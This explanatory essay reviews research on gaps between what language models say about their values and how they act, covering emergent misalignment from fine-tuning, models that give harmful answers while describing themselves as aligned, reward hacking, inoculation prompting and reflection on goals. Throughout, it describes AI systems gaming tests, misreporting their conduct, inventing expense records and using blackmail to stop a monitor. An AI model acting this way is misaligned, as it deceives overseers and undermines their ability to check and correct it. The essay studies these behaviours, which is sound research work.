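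Developers often have models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a mismatch between a model's stated values and its choices comes from answering too quickly, this should reduce it. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) tested whether it does in four steps, using 4,941 requests for advice that they had reworded so that none named a value.

1. For each request, the model states whether advice to this user should encourage, discourage or be neutral about each of the same ten values that Huang's team used.
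2. In a fresh prompt, it answers the user directly (the "fast" reply).
3. In another, it works through four steps of reasoning and then answers (the "slow" reply).
4. A second model reads each reply and labels which values it encourages or discourages. A value that the reply doesn't touch counts as neutral.

Suppose a user asks whether to take a job abroad or stay near a sick parent. The model has stated that its advice should encourage benevolence, security and self-direction, and it is neutral about the other seven values. Its reply urges the user to stay for the parent's sake, doesn't mention security, and warns against following personal wishes. The reply matches the stated values on benevolence, but is one step away on security and two on self-direction. The total is three steps out of a possible twenty, a distance of 0.15.

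The main score, macro-F1, is the average of separate scores for the three labels. Each label's score combines the share of its uses in the reply that match the statement with the share of its uses in the statement that reappear in the reply. In the example, "encourage" gets 0.50, "neutral" 0.93 and "discourage" 0, for an average of 0.48. Eight of the ten labels match, but the average is well below 0.8 because rare labels count as much as common ones.

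| Model | Fast reply | Slow reply | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

All four models did better than chance. Reasoning lowered agreement in three of them, by roughly a quarter of the gap between the fast score and chance, and raised it slightly in Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers call it *pseudo-deliberation* when a model's reasoning appeals to its stated values but leads to advice that departs from them.

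The decline is real but small. Over the full set of requests, GPT-4o's average distance rose from 0.169 for fast replies to 0.179 for slow ones, or from 3.4 to 3.6 steps out of twenty. On another sample of 500 requests, its macro-F1 fell only half as much, from 0.451 to 0.432.

Rakshit and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's reasoning with its final replies. Power, achievement and stimulation often appeared in the reasoning but not in the replies, while security and concern for people in general more often carried over. The researchers suspect that later training favors socially acceptable replies. But deliberating includes setting things aside, and someone who considers a job's prestige and decides it doesn't matter hasn't betrayed a value. The reasoning may also sometimes have produced advice that suited the case better than the model's original ratings did, which the test would count as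 a loss.

Using another model to score replies adds errors. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the labeling models (GPT-4.1 and its smaller version) agreed with human labels at about 0.62, while two people agreed with each other at 0.81. Even a perfectly consistent model would therefore score below 1, so comparing a model's fast and slow scores is more informative than measuring how far either falls below 1. Labeling errors would explain the difference between fast and slow replies only if the labeling models mislabeled one kind more often than the other, for instance because slow replies were longer or vaguer.

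The researchers then tried to reduce the mismatch. One system of models compared GPT-4o's fast replies with its stated values and rewrote them, raising the score from 0.451 to 0.577 after two rounds. Another system corrected only the reasoning and scored 0.444, barely above the 0.432 for uncorrected slow replies. The rewriting system used the same labeling method as the scoring, so some of its gain could come from learning what the labelers look for. But human raters who didn't know which reply was which also preferred the rewritten ones in 65 to 68 percent of the pairs where they had a preference.

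### Condemning an inference the model also makes

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for a double standard that an earlier study had found in people. In each session, the model read about a man and a woman at an airline, one a pilot and the other a flight attendant, and estimated the chance that the man was the pilot. After being told that one of the two had talked to air traffic control, the model revised its estimate.

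After some unrelated tasks, the model read that a man and a woman had each performed surgery, and that "Person X" thought the man more likely to be a doctor. It rated this judgment from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. People's typical ratings were 3 to 4, GPT-4o's were 2, and Claude's were 1, the lowest possible. Both models had earlier used gender in their own estimates, rating the man as more likely to be the pilot. Vitali and Banaji regard Person X's inference as statistically sound, so in their view the models gave low ratings to a kind of reasoning that they had used correctly themselves.

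The models' own estimates weaken the charge. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the man is the doctor and the woman the nurse, and that half of doctors but only 5 percent of nurses perform surgery. If we learn that the man has operated, his chance of being the doctor rises to 96 percent. If we learn instead that the woman has operated, hers rises to only 81 percent, so gender still matters. But if nurses never perform surgery, the chance rises to 100 percent in either case and gender makes no difference. In an earlier experiment in the series, both models estimated the share of nurses who operate at exactly zero in at least 99 percent of trials. On those figures, the man and the woman who had each performed surgery were equally likely to be doctors, and Person X was wrong.

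Person X's mistake may explain the low ratings for accuracy, but it hardly explains why Claude gave the lowest possible rating for fairness in all 840 of its sessions. The models did not rate the fairness of their own estimates, so the experiment shows a tension between how they reason and what they condemn, but not that they judge themselves by a softer standard.

### Hypothetical choices and played roles

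None of these choices had consequences. A related experiment by Vitali and Banaji shows that ratings and actions can differ even when both are imaginary. The models were told to imagine having money to share with Person X. Claude and GPT-4o both condemned a Person X who thought the man more likely than the woman to be a doctor. Claude gave this person nothing, and gave 15 cents to a Person X who thought the two equally likely. GPT-4o gave them almost the same amount (14 and 15 cents). Nobody received any money, so even the gifts were only statements about what the models would do. People's answers about imaginary temptations don't reliably predict how they act, and there is no obvious reason to trust a model's answers more.

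Role-play makes both the models' choices and their self-reports harder to interpret. Andric told models that they were advising a friend, because this made them less likely to hedge. But a person who would gladly help a neighbor move might tell an exhausted friend to rest instead of helping, without being a hypocrite. A self-report may also be a kind of role-play, in which the model describes the helpful assistant it was trained to imitate.

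Huang and colleagues tested how well four models take on a value when told to. The models picked the option that best expressed a named value 88.7 percent of the time. When they had to answer as a person who strongly held that value, their accuracy fell by 3.9 percent on average, with the largest drop in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average drop is too small for reluctance to play a role to explain most of the mismatches between what models say they value and what they choose. Kocielnik and colleagues found that giving models a character to play made their self-descriptions more consistent across conversations but did not make their behavior match those descriptions.

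### Agents that act

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, often with tools such as a browser or a company's files. Its actions leave a record, which makes them a better test of its values than a multiple-choice answer to a dilemma. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li, Shirado and Das, in which language models avoided open bias in their writing but still made biased decisions as agents. That is close to stating a rule and then breaking it, although a model that avoids biased language has not promised to decide fairly.

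Suppose Marta's firm uses an AI agent to complete its expense claims. The firm could ask the agent whether it would ever enter a taxi ride without a receipt. In a separate conversation, so that the answer couldn't act as an instruction, the firm could give it a hundred claims to complete, ten of them missing a receipt, and count how many rides it made up. The answer and the count would refer to the same act, so they could be compared directly, and a person could check the forms without relying on another model to label them.

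To find out whether the gap is stable, the firm would also have to show the agent its completed forms and ask again. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest something similar for future research, showing models where their earlier self-reports differed from their behavior and testing whether they can close the gap. An agent that still said it had never invented a ride after seeing the invented rides on its forms would be saying so with the same evidence that Marta has.

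## Language models trained to misbehave, and how they then describe themselves

The models in the previous section mostly behaved well, so there was little misconduct that they could have left out when describing themselves. Researchers can create clearer cases by training a model to misbehave and then asking it to describe itself. They usually train it by *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples. Each example pairs a request with an answer, and the model becomes more likely to give similar answers.

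Suppose Marta's firm fine-tuned its expense agent on a few thousand forms with invented taxi rides. As well as inventing rides, the agent might start giving dangerous medical advice, although the forms had nothing to do with medicine. Jan Betley and others found this pattern in 2025. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models began praising Nazis and lying about facts. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. A misaligned model acts against what its developers and users want, and the misalignment is emergent because the narrow training examples did not contain the broad misbehavior.

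### Models that rate themselves as harmful

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether models describe themselves differently after being trained to misbehave. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 programming tasks with insecure solutions. They then tried to reverse the effects, which they call realignment, by fine-tuning the same models on correct answers or secure code.

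At each stage, the models answered 320 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, ten times each, and GPT-4.1 rated the worst of the ten. The models also rated themselves in four ways. Three were direct, such as choosing between "harmless" and "harmful". In the fourth, the model had to answer an unrelated question in one language if it was harmless and in another if it was harmful. GPT-4.1's ratings and the self-ratings both run from 0 to 1 and were close to zero before any fine-tuning.

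| Model | Harmfulness of answers | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Wrong trivia, then realigned | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Insecure code, then realigned | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The misaligned models rated themselves as more harmful, and among the trivia models, those that behaved worse gave themselves worse ratings. Across all 15 versions, the correlation between harmfulness and self-rating was 0.79, far higher than the correlation between moral identity and conduct in people. But the 15 are versions of only three models, and the contrast between untouched and misaligned versions probably produces much of the correlation.

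The second row of the table is less reassuring, because realigning the trivia models undid about four-fifths of the rise in their self-ratings but less than half of the rise in harmful answers. On harmful answers, the largest model returned almost to normal (0.18), but the published averages imply that the two smaller ones fell only from about 0.67 to 0.55. The three sizes rated their own harmfulness at 0.14 on average. So after a partly successful repair, the smaller models described themselves as mostly harmless but still gave harmful answers.

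### Harmful models that describe themselves as aligned

Fine-tuning can also produce a mismatch between how a model behaves and how it describes itself. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned six copies of Qwen 2.5 32B, each on a different kind of bad example. For each model, they counted how many of 350 prompts drew at least one harmful answer in ten tries. They also showed each model 150 pairs of descriptions of AI systems and asked which system it resembled more. In one pair, one system challenged harmful stereotypes and the other considered gender equality unnecessary.

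| Fine-tuned on | Prompts that drew a harmful answer in ten tries | Chose the misaligned system |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice, bad medical advice, extreme sports | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the first three models *coherent personas* and the other three *inverted personas*. The split was similar but less sharp when they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 70B.

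Counting a prompt as harmful if any of ten answers is harmful makes a model look worse than it would in a typical conversation. A model that answers harmfully only one time in ten will do so at least once in ten tries on 65 percent of prompts. The insecure-code model might therefore be harmless most of the time, which would make the aligned system the closer match. (Its rate of harmful answers would be higher if some prompts were much riskier than others.) This can't explain why the security and legal models chose the aligned system, because they gave harmful answers on about as many prompts as the models that chose the misaligned one.

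A choice between two descriptions also can't show a partial change. On the graded self-ratings, the inverted models scored between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen. The GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on insecure code rated themselves 0.36 on a similar scale, so the two studies disagree less than their main results suggest.

In another test, each model saw its own answer to a prompt next to an answer that the original Qwen had written to be its opposite, and said which it would be more likely to produce. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97 percent of the time when that answer was harmless and 14 percent when it was harmful. The financial-advice model picked its own harmful answers 99 percent of the time, but its harmless ones no more often than chance. The test is better seen as another way of asking a model which kind of system it resembles. It tells us little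 about whether models recognize their own writing, because a model that always picked the harmless text would score 100 percent on its harmless answers and 0 percent on its harmful ones, close to the insecure-code model's scores.

None of this establishes a stable gap, but one test comes closer. Weckauff's team showed the models their own answers and asked what score an independent safety evaluator would give. All six models underestimated the harm in their harmful answers and overestimated it in their harmless ones. Their predictions were only slightly better than the ones they made in advance. But they made the same errors about other models' answers, so they weren't applying a softer standard to themselves. Any unsure rater who stays near the middle of the scale will also produce this pattern. The researchers didn't ask the inverted models to choose between the two descriptions again after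 seeing their harmful answers, which would have been a better test.

### Why self-description should follow conduct

The best-known explanation of emergent misalignment treats the AI assistant as a character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model first learns to imitate the people and fictional characters in its training text, because it has to predict what each would write next. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the assistant that users talk to, and each new example counts as evidence about who the assistant is. Someone who plants security holes in a customer's program is more likely than other people to be malicious, so training on such programs makes the assistant more like a malicious character, who would also give bad medical advice.

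This resembles self-signalling, except that the inference happens during training. It also predicts that a model's self-description will follow its conduct. A model that plays a malicious assistant will answer questions about itself as a malicious assistant would. Weckauff and colleagues point out that it can do this without examining itself, so an accurate self-rating may still be role-play. Vaugrante and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, since they studied only what the models wrote. The score predictions also fit the role-play explanation, because the coherent models called themselves misaligned but were no better than the inverted ones at predicting which of their own answers were harmful.

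The inverted models are harder for the persona account to explain, because they took on the malicious character's conduct but not its self-description. Weckauff's team suggest that some training examples strengthen the traits behind harmful conduct without strengthening those behind self-description, but they don't know what distinguishes these examples from the others. The inverted models may instead be playing a character who lies about himself, since code with undisclosed security holes is an example of concealment. But if a malicious character may either admit his malice or hide it, the persona account can't predict which a model will do. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how completely the persona account explains what AI assistants do.

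Weckauff's team also recorded the numbers that the models compute while writing, and found the direction in which these differ between harmful and harmless answers. They then found the direction in which the numbers differ between the models rating themselves as misaligned and rating themselves as aligned. The two directions were nearly at right angles, which suggests that the models represent conduct and self-assessment separately.

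This preliminary analysis can't explain the split between the two groups, because the directions were nearly at right angles in all six models, including the three whose self-descriptions matched their conduct. With thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are also likely to be nearly at right angles, and writing an answer is a different task from rating oneself. Still, if the models represented both in the same way, the directions should have been close together.

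Training could also change how models described themselves without much change in how they behaved. In some runs, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen on 600 examples of an assistant claiming to be conscious, and then on bad advice. These models rated themselves as more misaligned than models fine-tuned only on the bad advice, but gave harmful answers about equally often.

### Changing what a bad example implies

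If training examples work by implying something about the assistant, developers may be able to change the implication and keep the example. Marks and colleagues compare this to how a child praised for bullying learns to bully, while a child praised for playing a bully in the school play learns to act. In *inoculation prompting*, which uses the same idea, developers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behavior, then leave the instruction out when people use the model.

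Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model picked up both habits. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to the examples, the model learned to use capitals but answered in English after training. They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three sets of examples that cause emergent misalignment, one of them insecure code. The models still learned the narrow habit but showed much less broad misalignment. Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure during training to change the model as a whole.

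In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that inoculated models can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the ones from training. Even an instruction with the opposite meaning could trigger the misbehavior. Other remedies left the same problem. For example, GPT-4o trained on one-fifth insecure code and four-fifths ordinary helpful answers gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of standard questions, but to 22.3 percent when the prompt also told it to format its answer as Python code.

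This matters for self-reports because overseers would probably question a model in ordinary conversation, where it behaves well. Its answers could then be accurate about that setting but mislead overseers about how it behaves elsewhere. Mixtures like these are also more realistic than the training in most of the other studies, since developers don't normally fine-tune a model on only bad advice.

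### Teaching a model that cheating is acceptable

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a task by exploiting its checker. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes a set of tests might write one that quits before the tests run. Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learn to do this can become broadly misaligned, and that inoculation prompting prevents this misalignment.

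Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, asked whether a belief could replace the instruction. They reasoned that if a model already considered reward hacking acceptable, learning to hack should not make it behave like a bad character. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 invented documents that favored reward hacking, such as a magazine article dated 2035 about how the industry learned to value it. Afterwards the model wrote more approvingly of reward hacking, even when another model argued against it, and judged examples of its own hacking more leniently.

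The researchers then trained the model on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, and told it about two ways to cheat. They trained the original Llama in the same way for comparison. In the runs where the models learned to cheat, almost every answer was a hack by the end. To measure misalignment, they averaged ten scores between 0 and 1. Eight came from conversations in which another model probed for misconduct. The other two came from scenarios in which the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system, or frame a colleague for breaking the law.

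Models that had read the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 after learning to hack, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that hadn't. The groups had only four and five training runs, but their ranges don't overlap, which would happen in this direction by chance once in 126 times. A third group learned to hack with an inoculation prompt, such as one saying that hacking was helpful, aligned behavior in this case. They scored about the same as models that never learned to hack. So the same message prevented the misalignment when it was an instruction during training, but not when it was a belief that the model expressed beforehand.

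The blackmail scenario makes the comparison harder to interpret, because the documents had already raised misconduct there from about 0 to 0.9 before the model learned to hack. Without that scenario, learning to hack still raised the average score more in the model given the documents, from 0.298 to 0.432, than in the original Llama, where it rose only slightly, from 0.265 to 0.298.

Jose and Stastny suspect that documents can create a new association but can't easily break an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character that a model has absorbed from ordinary text. They trained a model on other documents that linked reward hacking to judging acts only by their consequences, and after it learned to hack, it did reason more in that way. The content of the first set of documents may also have mattered. The article they reproduce praises AI systems that find loopholes and report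 them, but the model learned to use loopholes without reporting them, so the standard it had learned to express may not have covered what it did. The experiment used one model and one set of problems, and 200 million words and word fragments of invented text is little compared with what Llama had read before.

Inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a replication at the UK AI Security Institute. An instruction that asked the model to hack even led to the highest average misalignment. But according to a discussion below the online report, misalignment was rare in every test except the one with the framed colleague, and the estimates were imprecise. As with the Ten Commandments reminder, there may have been too little misconduct for the instruction to reduce.

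## Would a stable gap in an AI system be harmless, misleading or destabilizing?

The closest example researchers have found of a stable gap in an AI system is three Qwen models that gave harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned. Nobody has tested whether the models would keep describing themselves that way when shown evidence that they aren't, so what follows is partly hypothetical.

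Suppose Marta's firm has an expense agent that invents taxi rides but still describes itself as honest after reading its own forms. The gap between its self-description and its conduct might be harmless, because the description has no effect on what the agent files. It might matter because people at the firm believe the description and check less. Or it might not last, and the agent might resolve the conflict in a way that nobody at the firm expected.

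### Harmless, if the conduct is good

On the first view, a system can reflect on its values, reach any conclusion about them and go on behaving as before, because its conduct has other causes. Most people seem to be at least partly like this. Ethics professors, for example, behaved much like other professors.

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, found something similar in language models. Six models rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tested it in trial conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that it had finished. In a third of the 54 runs the models had no assigned goal, in another third the goal was to make themselves happier, and in the rest it was to make themselves better. All six models usually wrote honesty, clarity and curiosity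 into their prompts, starting with the first version.

In one run, GPT-4o reached the 101st version of its prompt without declaring that it had finished. Stroganov took 20 of GPT-4o's rewrites and compared its answers under the old and new prompts. GPT-4o, also acting as the judge, showed no reliable preference in any of the 20 comparisons. Yet it had described one rewrite, which mostly swapped adjectives and section titles, as a "remarkable evolution". Here reflection seems to have changed how GPT-4o described itself but not how it behaved.

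But the comparison only showed that GPT-4o, the judge, found no difference in quality, and there was no outside test of conduct. GPT-5.1's rewrites did seem to affect its answers, since in 18 comparisons the judge preferred the answer under the old prompt eight times and the one under the new prompt three times. Models' questionnaire answers had also worked as instructions when they stayed in the conversation. A model reads its self-description as text and may follow it, whereas a person's private opinion of herself may have little influence on her next expense claim. The claim that conduct has other causes is therefore weaker for language models than for people.

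Even if that claim were true, the gap would be harmless only if the conduct were good. Suppose one of Marta's colleagues, who has never padded a claim, reads a book arguing that companies have no right to their profits. He can't find the flaw in it, but he keeps filing accurate claims. The gap between his reasoning and his conduct benefits the firm. Marta's gap harms it, because she could spend a weekend thinking about honesty and still pad another claim on Monday. An AI system of this kind would be as hard to talk out of bad conduct as into it. Before calling its gap harmless, the firm would need to know whether the system's conduct is good, and it can't learn that from the system's self-report.

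### Misleading, if overseers rely on the self-report

The view that a stable gap would be misleading depends on three premises: overseers let self-reports influence how closely they check a system, some harmful systems describe themselves as harmless, and further questions don't reveal which systems these are.

People do use self-reports as evidence. The essay *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* cites Claude Opus 3's statements, when seriously asked, that it accepts being shut down if better things follow. The essay also cites the model's conduct, such as its resistance to attempts to make it harmful.

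The evidence for the second premise is divided. According to Vaugrante and colleagues, models seem to recognize and reliably report how harmful they are. When their models rated their own misalignment from 0 to 1, those trained on wrong trivia averaged 0.90 and those trained on insecure code 0.39, compared with 0.04 for models without this training. But the three Qwen models that Weckauff and colleagues call inverted personas are exceptions.

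An invented example shows the effect of such a mixture. Suppose overseers interview 2,000 models, of which 100, or 5 percent, are harmful. Half of the harmful models admit it 98 percent of the time, and the other half never do. Harmless models never claim to be harmful. The overseers miss one of the 50 that usually admit it and all 50 that never do. They therefore release 51 harmful models and 1,900 harmless ones, so 2.6 percent of the released models are harmful. If all 100 harmful models had admitted it 98 percent of the time, the overseers would have released only two of them, and 0.1 percent of the released models would have been harmful.

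Repeating the interviews would help little. Even if repetition caught every harmful model that sometimes admits it, the other 50 harmful models would still pass and make up 2.56 percent of those released.

Suppose the overseers can also test conduct, and their test catches 90 percent of harmful models of either kind and never flags a harmless one.

| What the overseers do | Harmful models released | Share of released models |
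|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 5.0% |
| Interview only | 51 | 2.6% |
| Conduct test only | 10 | 0.5% |
| Interview, then conduct test | about 5 | 0.3% |

The interview is useful in every row where it appears. It does damage only when overseers skip the test because of it, since they then release 51 harmful models instead of 10 or fewer. So the second view depends as much on the overseers as on the system. The proportions in the example are loosely based on the Qwen models, and nobody knows how common either kind would be among models that developers release.

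The numbers would be the same if the 50 silent models were lying, but the remedy might differ. A model that lies about its conduct presumably represents the truth in its internal computations, where researchers could look for it, whereas a model with a stable gap might not represent itself as harmful at all. Von Hippel and Trivers similarly argued that people show fewer signs of deception when they believe their own story.

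A system that evaluates itself can also mislead itself. Stroganov searched 631 notes in which models justified their changes, evaluated them or explained why they had stopped. In these notes, the models never considered that an apparent improvement might be due to chance, although they typically relied on a single conversation per test.

### Destabilizing, if the system examines its own values

Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, distinguish alignment that would survive reflection from alignment that might not. They call a property of a system *reflectively stable* if the system would keep it when given the choice to modify itself. Training on human ratings, the usual method, improves a model's behavior without trying to achieve this. Their worry is that more capable agents will examine their values as a by-product of being good at long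 tasks:

1. An agent on a long task has a stack of goals. The expense agent might want to serve the firm, and therefore to complete Marta's March claims, and therefore to find a taxi receipt, and therefore to search her email.
2. To work well, it has to notice when a goal isn't worth pursuing and step back to the one above. If the email search fails, it should try the taxi company.
3. The most efficient rule is to step back as soon as reconsidering any goal in the stack would change what the agent does next. Stepping back earlier wastes time on re-deriving the same plan, and stepping back later wastes time on a plan the agent would have dropped.
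4. Applied without exception, this rule covers the goal at the top too. If the agent would give up serving the firm once it thought about it, the rule leads it to think about it and give up.

Before step 4, the agent falsely believes that its present conduct serves its deepest goals, and this belief survives because the agent never examines it. This resembles a stable gap, but Marta behaves worse than she thinks she does, while this agent behaves better than it would if it followed its own values. More self-knowledge would therefore make its behavior worse.

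Lucassen and colleagues tested parts of the argument. They told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to start solving quadratic equations by factoring, which didn't work for these equations. They interrupted the models at intervals to ask whether they should switch to the quadratic formula, then compared the answers with when the models actually switched. Another experiment looked for inconsistent preferences that a model might try to repair. They report that larger, more capable models showed more of both risk factors: switching when they said they should, and having unstable preferences. However, most of this evidence comes from comparing two models that are now old, and abandoning factoring is very different from abandoning one's instructions.

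Step 4 is also doubtful because people are better at reconsidering small decisions than large ones. Someone might give up looking for a receipt after ten minutes but stay in the wrong career for twenty years. AI agents may be similar, although those working on very hard problems would fail more often and so have more occasions to question their higher-level goals.

Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, gives a different reason to expect a model to examine its goals. Developers train models to clarify vague instructions, and a model's own top-level goals are vaguer than most instructions. The model might reach a benign conclusion, such as that its goal is simply to do what people ask, or it might decide that harmlessness matters most and requires forcing people to be safe. Herd thinks that nice models will tend to settle on nice goals,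 but that niceness is only one factor among several. As of September 2025, Herd had found no experiment that tested the idea directly. In one long conversation about its goals, Claude Opus 4.1 needed a lot of prodding, but it raised more or less unprompted the idea of preventing its later self from reinterpreting them, which may or may not be reassuring, depending on the interpretation it would preserve.

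Values could also change by becoming more general. In *People Can Start Investigating AI Value Reflection and Systematization*, Hua proposes studying whether AI systems replace specific values, such as not stealing and not cheating on a spouse, with a general one such as not harming people. If the expense agent replaced "don't invent receipts" with "don't harm anyone", it might conclude that inventing a receipt for forty euros harms nobody. Hua doesn't think this is a real problem in current models, but thinks they are capable enough for researchers to learn how to measure it.

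Stroganov's results give that assessment limited support, because the models had no record of misconduct to confront. When they had no assigned goal, none of the 134 prompts they wrote contained words for domination, deception or seeking power. Their stated values did change, though. In 22 of the 54 runs, a model stopped using words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty that it had used earlier, sometimes just because it was being brief. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended one run with an eight-word prompt.

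### Whether a conflict has to be resolved

On a simpler version of the third view, an agent that reads its forms and finds rides it invented must stop inventing them, stop thinking of itself as honest, or change its values so that inventing rides is acceptable. Overseers would welcome either of the first two changes but should worry about the third.

"Must" is too strong for people, who in the confrontation experiments sometimes explained the evidence away or changed nothing. It may also be too strong for models. In 2026 a researcher gave five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, system prompts that described their identity and contained deliberate contradictions. For example, a model might be told both that it persists across conversations and that nothing about it persists. The model then rated how much it would like to switch to each of several other identities.

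Across all the ratings, every coherent identity scored better than its contradictory version. But models running on a contradictory identity rated it, on average, above all the alternatives in 36 of 48 set-ups, and second in the other 12. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 produced most of this effect, and GPT-4o rarely mentioned a contradiction. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions, but sometimes excused them, for instance as a fair reflection of its uncertainty about itself, or set the planted sentences aside and endorsed the rest. The researcher found no case in which it made such excuses for an identity that wasn't its own. It was applying a softer standard to itself, which is what psychologists look for in people.

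The experiment shows that an AI system can recognize a contradiction in its self-description and keep that description, at least within one conversation. It doesn't show that the same would happen with a record of misconduct, because the contradictions concerned what the model is, not what it had done. The ratings also recorded only stated preferences. The more advanced models were less attached to their contradictory identities, so this stability may fade as models improve.

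### Where the comparison with people fails

Much of the case for stable gaps comes from human psychology, and AI systems differ from people in ways that affect whether such a gap would be harmless, misleading or destabilizing.

According to the theory of self-concept maintenance, people limit how much they cheat because they want to feel good about themselves. Herd argues that language models lack the brain mechanisms behind human empathy and social reward, and that their values are closer to habits. If so, a model's favorable description of itself would not limit how badly it could behave. This favors the view that a stable gap between the two would be misleading.

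Reputation supports the same conclusion. Marta's reputation depends on colleagues who might one day compare what they know about her. A model has something like an audience during training, when raters score its answers and may well prefer modest, friendly descriptions of good values. Developers are also unlikely to release a model that calls itself dangerous. Both pressures directly reward a model for describing itself well, but they reward good conduct only as far as somebody checks it.

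Human memory fades, possibly in a flattering direction, but a language model usually has no memory of earlier conversations to distort. A commenter on *LLM AGI will have memory and memory changes alignment* notes that a model's weights, the numbers set in training, stay frozen after release, so it learns almost nothing lasting from use. Its conclusions about itself disappear when the conversation ends, which makes a stable gap more likely to be harmless. The commenter also expects developers to add lasting memory, because agents need it to do people's jobs. One bad conclusion could then be enough, as Herd points out, which makes it more plausible that the gap would be destabilizing.

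A model also runs in many copies. If reflection led to a dangerous conclusion in one conversation out of 100,000, a person might never reach it in a lifetime, while a model with a million conversations a day would reach it about ten times daily. This is a reason to think a stable gap would be destabilizing, especially if copies share their notes. Running many copies also helps overseers, who can give a model the same case a thousand times and count how often it acts in each way.

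Logs, the stored records of what a system did, can be complete, unlike Marta's drawer of receipts. Overseers who read them don't need the system's self-report, which weakens the case that a stable gap would be misleading. If a system read its own logs correctly, it would face the conflict more often than a person does, which supports the view that the gap would be destabilizing. But in one of Stroganov's runs, a copy of Claude Opus 4.5 complained that the word "sycophancy" appeared several times in its own prompt, when it didn't appear at all. Unlike most of the Romanian passers-by, it admitted the mistake at once when the copy testing it pointed this out.

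Finally, developers can retrain a model, whereas the firm can't retrain Marta. If they judge the retraining by the model's conduct, they can correct a gap before it does much damage, which gives some support to the view that a stable gap is harmless. But they may stop too early if they rely on the model's self-reports, as they could have with the realigned trivia models.

### An experiment that would separate the answers

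Researchers could train some expense agents that invent rides and call themselves honest, and others that file accurate claims. Half of each group would read their own forms with any invented rides marked, and the other half would read another agent's forms. Each agent would then write notes that it could consult in later conversations. Finally, the researchers would ask for self-reports in separate conversations, count invented rides on new claims, and observe how the agents handle an unrelated task, such as approving refunds.

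| Answer | Self-report after reading its own record | Invented rides | Conduct on the other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | May change | No change | No change |
| Misleading | Still "honest" | No change | No change |
| Destabilizing | May change | More or fewer | Changes, perhaps differently in each agent |

The well-behaved agents are essential because people who call the gap destabilizing worry that reflection makes a good agent worse. If only the bad agents changed, and they invented fewer rides, that would be good for the firm.

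Agents would behave the same way whether the gap was harmless or misleading, so no experiment on the agents alone can decide between the two. Researchers would also have to study the overseers. They could show half of them the results of the conduct tests and the other half the same results plus the agents' self-reports, and count how many harmful agents each half released. If the overseers who saw the self-reports released more, the gap would be misleading in practice.

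To detect a fall in invented rides from 30 to 20 percent with 80 percent power, the researchers would need about 290 claims in each group. Copies of an agent can complete thousands of claims in an afternoon, but 290 claims by copies of one agent are more like one person's claims over many years than like the claims of 290 people. The Weckauff results show that an agent's behavior depends heavily on its training examples, so the researchers would need many separately trained agents, which would take much more computing than collecting the claims.
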